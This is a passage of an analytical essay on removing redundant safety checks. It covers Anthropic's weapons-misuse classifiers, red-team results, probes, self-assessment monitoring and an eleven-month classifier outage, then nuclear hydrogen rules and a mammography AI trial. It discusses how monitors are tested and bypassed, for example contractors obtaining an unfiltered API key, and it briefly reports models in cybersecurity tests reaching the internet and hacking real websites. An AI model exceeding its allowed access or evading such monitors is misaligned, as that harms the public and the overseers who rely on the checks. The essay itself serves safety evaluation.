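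Google's advice therefore suits failures that are frequent, easy to notice in other ways and quick to repair. An alert about one slow database can usually be removed if another alert fires whenever users' requests are slow. Google prefers alerts on symptoms, such as slow requests, to alerts on their possible causes. The chapter also tells engineers to ask whether a rule detects "an otherwise undetected condition" that is urgent. According to a footnote, losing a system's last spare is urgent even though users notice nothing. An alert for that might fire less than once a quarter and still be worth keeping.

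### Leave-one-out tests for model inputs

Machine-learning models accumulate inputs in much the same way. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe inputs that add almost nothing to a model's accuracy. A team may have added them in a batch without testing each one, or newer inputs may have made them redundant. Sculley and colleagues recommend regular leave-one-out tests, which measure how well the model performs when each input is removed in turn, and deleting the inputs it doesn't need.

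Keeping an unneeded input has its own risks. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that adopts new product numbers but leaves both the old and new numbers in its model. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products, and a year later somebody deletes the code that supplies them. The researchers also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system. A forgotten safety check could do similar damage if an update made it start blocking everything.

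Leave-one-out tests, which remove one component at a time, work better for model inputs than for safety checks. An input is meant to improve ordinary predictions, so average accuracy is a fair measure of its value. Removing a safety check that affects only nine decisions in 10 million barely changes average accuracy. A team can also retrain a model without an input, and the model may then compensate by using the remaining inputs differently. A safety check won't compensate for the loss of another unless somebody retrains it. For both inputs and checks, leave-one-out tests can make each overlapping component look unnecessary.

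Sculley and colleagues point out that improving one model can make a combined system worse. Suppose A and B each miss 10 of 100 harmful requests, and only one request gets past both. Engineers then improve A so that it misses only 5, but B also misses 3 of those. The pipeline now misses 3 requests instead of 1, and the number caught only by B has fallen from 9 to 2. An ablation of B is therefore out of date once A changes, even if the change improves A.

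The same paper recommends action limits, which cap what an automated system can do, such as how many bids it places or how many messages it marks as spam, and alert a person when the system reaches the cap. Engineers should set a limit loosely enough that it doesn't go off without good reason, which means it should hardly ever act. A well-set limit would therefore appear to contribute nothing in a leave-one-out test over an ordinary month.

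### Quality alerts and catastrophe checks

Quality alerts differ from catastrophe checks mainly in how soon a team discovers that removing one was a mistake. If a team deletes an alert about slow pages and the pages become slow, users soon complain and the team puts the alert back. If the team deletes a filter for requests about biological weapons, nobody who gets a dangerous answer has any reason to complain, so the team might not discover the mistake until there is an attack.

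The more valuable check can also be the more likely one to go a year without an alert. Suppose two rules each cost $5,000 a year to maintain, and nothing else would catch the problems they look for. The first catches a fault that occurs once in five years and costs $10,000, so it prevents an average of $2,000 of harm a year, less than its maintenance cost. The second catches an event that occurs once in 1,000 years and costs $1 billion, so it prevents an average of $1 million of harm a year. The first rule has an 82% chance of producing no alerts in a given year, and the second has a 99.9% chance.

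A team can remove a quality alert if it hasn't fired for a few months and a symptom alert covers the same problem. For a check meant to prevent a catastrophe, the team needs to measure what the check catches that the others miss, usually with a seeded test, and to repeat the measurement over time. In a report on its protections against helping people make weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic expects the effectiveness of its safeguards to change as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

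A team should remove even a catastrophe check if good tests show that it catches nothing the other checks miss. People will ignore a check that raises too many false alarms, but it may still be worth keeping if it passes its flags to a second stage, as the fast filter in auto mode does, instead of blocking requests or paging people by itself.

### One classifier in place of two

Filters for weapons-related requests are among the clearest examples of checks against catastrophe that AI companies run. GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, lists monitoring as one of five kinds of safeguard that developers currently use against extreme misuse. Anthropic dropped one of its filters while redesigning the system around it, and published enough detail for readers to judge the evidence for removing it.

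In the older system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer without seeing the prompt. Testers found attacks that exploited this division. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then uses it as context to assess the answer while the model is still writing.

Cunningham and colleagues removed the output classifier, a smaller model, and kept the input classifier. They found that their standard input classifier also worked on whole exchanges without special training, so they used it to check both inputs and answers. The new system cost about 50% more to run because a larger model now read every answer, so saving money was not the reason for the removal.

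Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for getting each system to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate fell from 1.9 to 0.9 per 100,000 queries.

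These counts are too small to show that the new system was safer. It received 24.5% of all the queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 discoveries would have had a 24.5% chance of being in the new system, and the expected number there would be 3.7. The chance of finding two or fewer is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³

which comes to about 25%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a new system that is about a twentieth as vulnerable as the old one to a new system that is twice as vulnerable. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the discoveries as independent and a tester who finds one weakness may find the next more easily.

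The other test results don't add much. Four attacks on the old system and one on the new system got answers to all eight questions, but the rates are almost the same: four in 695,000 queries and one in 226,000. The attack on the new system took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 for those on the old system. That is encouraging, but it is a single attack and the testers reported their own hours. The two systems also protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

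Two other pieces of evidence support the exchange classifier more strongly. It reads the part of the exchange that the known attacks relied on hiding from one or the other of the old pair of classifiers. It also refused 0.038% of real traffic in its first week of use, compared with 0.073% for the old pair. At 10 million requests a month, that would mean 3,500 fewer refusals, most of them probably false alarms.

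None of this evidence shows whether the output classifier would catch attacks that the exchange classifier misses. Cunningham and colleagues note that the two could be used together, but they chose the simpler design and didn't test a system with both. An easy test would be to run the old output classifier on stored transcripts of attacks that got past the exchange classifier and count how many it flags.

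Adding the output classifier back might not help even if it caught some of those attacks, because Anthropic set the thresholds of both systems so that each refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. An added classifier would account for some of those refusals, so the exchange classifier would have to become less strict to keep the total at 0.1%. Suppose the exchange classifier catches 95 of 100 attacks when it can refuse the full 0.1% and 92 when it can refuse half that. An output classifier that used the other half would have to catch more than 3 of the remaining 8 to be worth adding.

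### Cheap first stages and probes

To reduce the cost, Anthropic next put a small exchange classifier in front of one three times its size. The small one sends about 10% of traffic to the large one and accounts for about 77% of the total cost because it processes ten times as much. The two-stage system cost less than a fifth as much to run as the single exchange classifier, although an updated, more efficient large classifier would have cut the cost to a third by itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a light filter flags sensitive topics and a more expensive classifier then checks the flagged content.

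Anthropic then tried a probe, which adds almost no computation because its input is internal activity that the protected model has already produced. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had never been used for training. It caught almost as many attacks as the larger of the two classifiers and more than the smaller one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

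The probe also complemented the larger classifier better than the smaller classifier did. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the checks ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. Averaging the two classifiers' scores gave only a modest improvement and required more compute.

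This fits the idea that checks which work differently tend to have different weaknesses, but a correlation between rankings measures that only indirectly. The correlation covers all the attacks, including the great majority that every check catches, whereas a decision about removal depends on the few that get through. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each average using the same attacks on which they measured the result, which would inflate it. That probably didn't matter much, because equal weights worked nearly as well. They cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover the very long prompts on which some of Google DeepMind's probes failed.

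Averaging scores differs from any-flag and all-flag arrangements because removing a check can add some blocks and take away others. Suppose a system blocks an exchange if the average of two scores is above 2. It would block an exchange with scores of 0 and 5, but not if the team removed the check that scored 5 and kept the same threshold. It would allow an exchange with scores of 1 and 2.5, but removing the check that scored 1 would lead to a block. The team therefore has to set a new threshold before it can fairly measure what the removed check contributed.

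In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The table compares the four systems.

| System | Running cost compared with the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
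| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest observed rate of vulnerabilities, about 0.5 per 100,000 queries. But testers found only one, so the true rate could be as high as 2.4, which is above the rate observed for the old pair. The evidence is stronger if the three newer systems are grouped together, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If that group were as vulnerable as the old pair, a result this favourable would occur only about 4% to 5% of the time. But by the time Anthropic tested the last two systems, it had also changed the underlying models, four of the eight questions and the rewards for testers, so the result doesn't show how much reading whole exchanges helped.

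The saving is much clearer, since the final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. A check that uses as little compute as the probe is worth keeping even if it catches only a few cases that the other checks miss.

### Self-assessment

Anthropic has since added another layer that could easily look redundant. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. Following a short added instruction, Claude reports whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The assessment needs little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts the addition at less than 2% in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*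 (2026).

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures don't show whether self-assessment finds misuse that the stronger classifier misses, because the test treats the stronger classifier's verdicts as correct and counts anything that only self-assessment catches as a false alarm.

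Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网, one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate online scams.

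Those 100,000 violations all came from one customer, so they count as one discovery. The accounts also omit how much misuse the other methods found that self-assessment missed, so they show that the layer adds something but not how much. Part of its advantage may come from coverage, because a cheap monitor can run on every conversation while a stronger classifier may be too expensive to run on all of them. Self-assessment would be worth keeping either way, but a team with a larger budget would want to know whether running the stronger classifier more widely would find the same misuse.

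A false-alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for a filter that blocked individual requests, because in the two-check example it would stop about 100,000 harmless requests a month. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. A customer with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 10 flags by chance, while one whose conversations were mostly abusive would collect hundreds. Grouping helps reveal large-scale misuse, but does little to reveal a single dangerous request from a new account.

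Some misuse is visible only across groups of conversations. Anthropic runs a monitor that summarises conversations and then summarises those summaries, partly to find operations such as click farms, where each request may look harmless on its own. If an ablation counted harmful requests one at a time, this monitor could score zero.

A team can get some idea of how a check would handle unfamiliar misuse by leaving a whole category out of its training. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested self-assessment on those categories. Its catch rate barely fell, and it still caught at least 80% of the fraud. However, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that specialised detectors recognised some known attack patterns but caught almost nothing when the technique was new. General-purpose models did much better when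 simply asked whether a question was harmful.

Leaving out a category can't reveal every blind spot, because testers can only leave out categories they have thought of. Self-assessment also learned from the verdicts of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it is likely to miss kinds of harm that model doesn't recognise.

O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises the different concern that self-assessment asks Claude to judge the same conversation in which it was persuaded to cooperate, whereas a separate classifier is isolated from the persuasive prompt. A prompt that gets Claude to comply could therefore also stop it from recognising the misuse. It might not, because models often answer questions that they can recognise as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it could recognise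 as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Self-assessment could therefore still help, although an attacker who knows about it could try to manipulate it too. O’Shei suggests keeping it together with fixed controls that the model can't get around by argument.

Zhang and colleagues also used what self-assessment found to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. As those classifiers learn to catch the same misuse, self-assessment will catch fewer cases that they miss. An ablation run afterwards would not measure how much self-assessment had helped improve them.

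## What an eleven-month classifier outage at Anthropic showed

The eleven-month outage was an accidental ablation of a weapons filter. In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the outage in August. According to Constantin, who quotes the report, roughly 50,000 people had access during the outage and generated about 133 million exchanges.

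Anthropic had meant to be much more selective about whom it exempted from the classifiers. In May 2025 it said that it manually vetted anyone it exempted, looking at their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. But outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a "CB-1" threat actor. *CB Threat Models* explains that CB-1 refers to AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The great majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

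### One flag for blocking and logging

The contractors' traffic carried a flag, a software setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have blocked.

If the outage had turned off only the blocking, the classifiers would have kept running in shadow mode. Anthropic would have had their verdicts on 133 million exchanges, and staff could have looked into a suspicious contractor within days. Without the log, staff could find harmful requests only by going back to the raw transcripts.

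The missing log also made the outage harder to notice. In the month of shadow running described earlier, Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of live traffic. At that rate, the contractors' roughly 400,000 exchanges a day would have produced about 200 flags, so even one day with none would have been a clear sign that something was broken. An engineer who counted the decisions changed by the classifiers on this traffic would have found none in eleven months, and might have proposed removing the classifiers.

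*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on an independent blog, recommends keeping logs separate from the switch that controls blocking. It also recommends regular seeded tests. One planted request a day on the human-feedback platforms would have exposed this outage almost immediately.

### The retrospective review

After finding the gap, Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content in every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Many came from red-teaming, in which people try to get a model to misbehave so that the company can fix the weakness.

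| Source of the flagged transcripts | Transcripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | 63% |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 32% |
| Everyone else | 62 | 5% |

The red-teaming figure is the total minus the other two. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. Constantin reports that they found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

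The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this review. The Risk Report concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could have passed off questions about pathogens as testing. Even if 30 of the 378 transcripts are read and contain no misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 could still contain some, at the 95% confidence level. Reading more of them might not help much, because a sincere request for a weapon and a tester's imitation of one can look identical. Anthropic would probably learn more by comparing each transcript with the tester's assigned task.

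Sonnet 5 may also have missed harmful conversations. Anthropic could estimate how many by listing the red-teaming sessions meant to elicit help with biological weapons and counting how many Sonnet 5 flagged. The 1,197 flags also don't show what the original classifiers would have blocked, because Sonnet 5 is a different check with its own errors.

Anthropic's reassurance rests partly on most of the conversations having been short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, gives the reasoning: meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated use over weeks, not a handful of exchanges. But the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so some of them could have built up an answer through many short conversations. Grouping the flagged transcripts by person would show whether anyone did.

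The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also doubts the premise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he agrees that sustained use is more dangerous, but points out that someone trying to build a weapon may be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single conversation that solved one of them could make a large difference. This seems right for a person who already has a laboratory and most of the skills, but less so for a beginner.

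### Whether the classifiers were unnecessary

A team that wanted to drop the classifiers could point out that 133 million exchanges took place without them and nothing bad seems to have happened. If none of those exchanges involved misuse, the upper bound on the misuse rate would be about 2 in 100 million by the rule of three.

That bound is far too low, because the exchanges weren't independent. Whether someone wants to build a weapon depends mostly on the person, and a contractor with harmless intentions will send thousands of harmless messages, so counting people is better than counting exchanges. If the review would have caught every malicious person and found none among 50,000 people, the upper bound on the share of malicious people is 6 in 100,000. If it would have caught only half of them, the bound doubles to 12 in 100,000.

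Even a rate of six in 100,000 would mean three people among the contractors and 600 in a service with 10 million users. It would be unacceptable for Claude to give even one of them the missing step for a pandemic pathogen.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* has since provided some evidence about ordinary users. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) counts five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have supported the development of weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that those five cases came from 10 million users. A group of 50,000 people drawn from the same population would contain 0.025 such cases on average, so it would contain none about 97.5% of the time. Even if Anthropic had found only one in twenty of the actual cases, the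 group would still have a 61% chance of containing none. A clean result from the contractors is therefore about what we should expect whether or not the classifiers are needed for the public.

Even the five cases are ambiguous. In one, Anthropic was worried partly because the work seemed intended for a military research institute. But the company told a reporter that it didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If investigators studying a single case can't determine what the user intended, a model skimming millions of messages will sometimes misjudge intent too.

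The contractors also differed from anonymous public users in ways that would make misuse rarer. They worked for a vendor that knew who they were, they had tasks to do, and they could have lost their jobs for misuse. But a malicious person who learned that contractors had unfiltered access would have had a good reason to apply.

We don't know how many contractors realised that the classifiers were off. Those who assumed that Claude would block a dangerous request may never have tried one, so the classifiers may have deterred people even during the outage.

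According to Anthropic, as reported by The New York Times, tests in 2025 showed that its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, but its current models are better at complex scientific work. So a malicious contractor might have got little useful help for much of the outage, but the same lapse with today's models could be considerably more dangerous.

The potential harm is so large that the classifiers could be worth their cost even if they almost never mattered. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By that estimate, classifiers that removed a one-in-a-million annual chance of such an event would be worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Eleven months without such an event is too short a period to show whether the classifiers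 remove a one-in-a-million chance or none.

### Why Anthropic raised its risk estimate

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for contractors. It now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has gone back and changed its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". As ai.rud.is explains, this rating concerns chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist. (Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but that was because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

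Raising a risk estimate can be reasonable even after a review finds no misuse. The review covered only what had passed through one gap, and the existence of that gap was also evidence about how well Anthropic knew its own system. According to Constantin, the company wrote that finding the gap made it more inclined to suspect similar problems it hadn't found.

Undiscovered gaps in a classifier's coverage can matter more than its quality. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of the attacks it screens, but 2% of all attacks arrive by a route it doesn't cover. About 3% of attacks would get through, and a perfect classifier would only reduce that to 2%. More would get through if attackers looked for the uncovered route. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that if someone claimed to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that the person had found a route without classifiers, rather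 than a prompt that they missed.

Anthropic's safeguards had other gaps. In April 2026 an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. The key gave access to several models. For about two weeks these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without the blocking biological classifiers. Filters meant to keep a set of transcripts about deceptive AI behaviour out of Claude's training data were also misconfigured for several generations of models.

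Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic didn't notice when models in a cybersecurity test had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions, three of which involved hacking real websites. The company found out through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts found four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which models had reached the open internet.

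With so many examples, Anthropic was right to raise the estimate. The size of the increase is unclear because "low" and "very low" have no published probabilities. Mowshowitz thinks the company is worried about the right thing, and is troubled that such mistakes last so long and affect so much traffic. He still considers the report moderately good news overall, since he had expected mistakes at least this bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He accepts "low, but not negligible" as a reasonable description of the biological risk for now.

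ai.rud.is is harsher about the outage, calling it "not a minor incident regardless of outcome" because the same fault that disabled the control also silenced its log. Constantin wants someone outside the company to check the findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has the power to request an external review of the report but hasn't used it. Constantin also notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That makes it impossible to tell whether Anthropic has more gaps than other developers or has simply looked harder for them.

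### Outages as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being measured. An outage that affects users at random comes close to this. If a fault had disabled the classifiers on half of Anthropic's servers, and the company had assigned users to servers randomly, it could have compared the two groups. But the internal-use flag exempted an entire workforce, so there was no similar group with the classifiers on.

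Once the classifiers were running on the contractors' traffic, Anthropic could use the log to calculate how many requests per million the classifiers blocked. If the contractors and their tasks had stayed much the same, that rate would be a reasonable guide to what the classifiers would have blocked during the outage. It would be less reliable if contractors heard about the repair and became more careful.

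The outage can show how often a hazard arises among the people it exposed. Here it arose rarely, if at all, with an upper bound of 6 in 100,000 people if the review caught everyone. That would help Anthropic decide how closely to supervise a similar group of contractors using similar models. It doesn't give a rate for the public or for attackers who know that a filter is gone.

The outage also doesn't measure how good the classifiers are, because they can't catch attacks that nobody makes. Of the three factors set out earlier, it provides evidence about *h*, the share of cases that are harmful, but almost none about *c*, the share of the other checks' misses that the classifiers would catch. The absence of an attack doesn't show that nobody got help, since anyone who did might need years to use it.

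The red-teaming transcripts are more useful for estimating *c*, because the red-teamers were trying to get dangerous answers. Anthropic could run the original classifiers on the conversations in which Claude gave one. If Claude refused nearly every time, the classifiers would have had little left to catch. If it often complied and the classifiers would have stopped most of those answers, that would be strong evidence for keeping them, even though no contractor seems to have misused Claude while they were off.

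## Removals approved on evidence: nuclear plants and breast screening

Anthropic's classifier outage was an accident, but people in two other fields removed a safety measure deliberately and collected evidence to support the decision. In 2003, after about 20 years of research into reactor accidents, US nuclear regulators stopped requiring a device for controlling hydrogen. In a Swedish trial, researchers replaced the second reading of most mammograms with AI support for half the women, then counted the cancers that screening had missed.

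### Regulatory Guide 1.174

A US nuclear plant often needs the regulator's approval to drop or relax a safety measure that its licence depends on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes one way to make the case. It expects a proposed change to meet five principles:

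1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the plant is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It leaves sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The plant monitors the effects afterwards.

For the fourth principle, the guide gives numerical limits on core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats, and on large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can shelter or leave.

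| Added core damage, per reactor per year | Added large early releases, per reactor per year | How the commission treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it only if the plant's totals are below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases |
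| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

As with decommissioning under IEC 61511, the number of times a measure has acted isn't enough to decide whether it can be removed. By the rule of three, confirming a core damage frequency below 1 in 1 million a year would take about 3 million reactor-years without core damage. Plants instead calculate the frequencies with a probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the faults that could start an accident, work out which further failures would let it continue, and add up the resulting frequencies.

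### Why a small calculated risk is not enough

The calculation covers only the failures that the analysts thought of and knew how to model. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 years, and three systems can each prevent it from damaging the core. Each system fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, removing one raises the frequency of core damage from 1 in 1 billion a year to 1 in 10 million, well within the lowest band.

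Now suppose the analysts overlooked a power supply that the other two systems share, and those two always fail together. Removing the third system then raises the frequency from 1 in 10 million a year to 1 in 100,000. The true increase is about 100 times the calculated one and almost large enough for the commission to refuse to consider the change.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires defence in depth as well as a small calculated risk, partly because of this kind of unforeseen failure. The guide lists seven things to examine. A plant should keep a reasonable balance between preventing accidents and limiting their effects, and shouldn't rely too heavily on procedures in place of equipment. It should preserve redundancy, defences against common-cause failure, the separate physical barriers that hold in radioactive material, and defences against human error. It should still meet the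 intent of its original design criteria.

Small increases can also add up. A hundred changes that each added 0.9 in a million to the yearly frequency of core damage would add 90 in a million, nearly all of the 1-in-10,000 total in the table. The commission therefore expects plants to track the cumulative effect of their changes. It also doesn't let them offset an increase in risk from common faults with a decrease in risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

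The guide's limits are approximate, and the operator of a plant slightly above one can still argue its case, for example by showing that the calculation was pessimistic. The commission acknowledges that it could have let plants drop any measure that cost more than its safety benefit justified, provided that the public still had adequate protection. It chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging. As a result, plants will keep some measures that aren't worth what they cost.

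### What hydrogen recombiners were for

When reactor fuel gets too hot, its zirconium casing reacts with steam and produces hydrogen. The hydrogen can burn or explode in the containment, the strong structure around the reactor. A recombiner gradually removes the hydrogen by combining it with oxygen to make water.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003) describes the history of the hydrogen rule, 10 CFR 50.44. The 1978 version required plants to prepare for a loss of coolant in which up to 5% of the fuel casing reacted. Five months later, about 45% of the casing reacted in the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

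The commission responded by adding requirements for the containments that hydrogen was most likely to break. It also sponsored research into severe accidents, which are worse than those a plant's designers had to plan for. The research showed that the 5% release was too small to cause an early containment failure. Almost all the risk from hydrogen came from severe accidents, and the recombiners did little to reduce it because they were designed for a small, slow release.

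In later modelling of a severe accident at the Surry plant in Virginia, the hydrogen produced ranged from 250 to 600 kilograms and averaged about 400, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Measurement and Control of Combustible Gas Generation and Dispersal* (2020). Much of it appeared within the first few hours. On the same basis, a reaction involving only 5% of the casing would produce about 36 kilograms.

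The recombiners therefore added no protection in either kind of accident. The containment would survive the smaller accident without them, and in a severe accident they couldn't remove hydrogen as fast as it was produced. This is much stronger evidence for removal than a record of never having been needed, because it explains why they wouldn't help in future accidents either.

### What the commission removed and kept

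The 2003 rule dropped the requirement for recombiners and for backup systems that vented hydrogen. It kept the measures that mattered in severe accidents, and these measures differed by containment type.

| Containment | Main protection against hydrogen | Decision in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (Mark I and II) | An atmosphere with too little oxygen for hydrogen to burn | Keep |
| Medium (Mark III and ice condenser) | Igniters that burn hydrogen before much accumulates | Keep |
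| Large | Size and strength, plus a likelihood that sparks will burn the hydrogen early | No special equipment required |

All existing plants also had to keep the air in the containment mixed, so that hydrogen couldn't collect in one place, and to keep their hydrogen monitors. The commission let plants use cheaper, commercial-grade monitors. One manufacturer warned that radiation and airborne particles might disable them in an accident, and the commission replied that plants would still have to choose monitors that worked in those conditions.

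The change began partly with a petition from Bob Christie, an engineer who believed that some of the hydrogen rules made plants less safe. Simulator training gave his view some support, because it had shown that the requirement to have hydrogen monitors running within 30 minutes of an accident distracted operators from more urgent work. But the commission rejected Christie's request to drop the monitors and the mixing requirement altogether.

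A campaign group, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, objected that the changes served only the industry's financial interests. It also wanted the igniters to work during a station blackout, when a plant loses its normal and emergency AC power. The commission said it was already studying that question separately. The gap was real, because the commission's conclusion about medium containments assumed that the igniters worked, but ordinary recombiners wouldn't have closed it because they also need electricity.

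Another weakness was the reliance on plant staff to deal with hydrogen that accumulated after the first 24 hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought they would have time to vent it or take other action, using accident guidelines that the industry had adopted voluntarily. That is reasonable if staff still have power and access to the equipment, but a severe accident may deprive them of both.

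### The review after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A hydrogen explosion damaged the building around its Unit 1 reactor (National Academies, *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security*, 2016). The reactor's Mark I containment had a low-oxygen atmosphere, but hydrogen had leaked into the surrounding building, which held ordinary air.

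The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants with Mark I and II containments to install reliable vents, and later required vents that would work after core damage began. It also required plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and plants with igniters arranged backup power for them. The commission's *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6*, from 2016, then concluded that plants did not need further protection against hydrogen.

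In 2020 the commission relied on computer models of severe accidents to reject a petition for stricter rules from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. In the Surry analysis, no simulated accident led to early containment failure from burning hydrogen. In models of an ice-condenser containment, hydrogen caused early failures only when the igniters weren't working, which supports the decision to keep the igniters.

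Many plants in other countries, by contrast, have installed or are installing passive recombiners, which use a catalyst and need no electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that such measures could help in some accidents but doesn't think the benefit is large enough to require them at existing American plants. The case against the old recombiners is strong, but it doesn't settle whether the newer kind would be worth having. One new American reactor design, which falls under stricter rules for reactors licensed after 2003, includes passive recombiners.

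The American system also makes a removal hard to reverse. A plant can drop a measure if doing so adds little risk, but the commission generally imposes a new requirement on existing plants only if it would make them substantially safer. A measure with a modest benefit could therefore be removed and later fail the test for reinstatement, even if its benefit hadn't changed.

### The MASAI trial

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, although Lund University notes that they are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could safely reduce their workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result.

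Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. They accepted any woman eligible for the national programme, which covers ages 40 to 74, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

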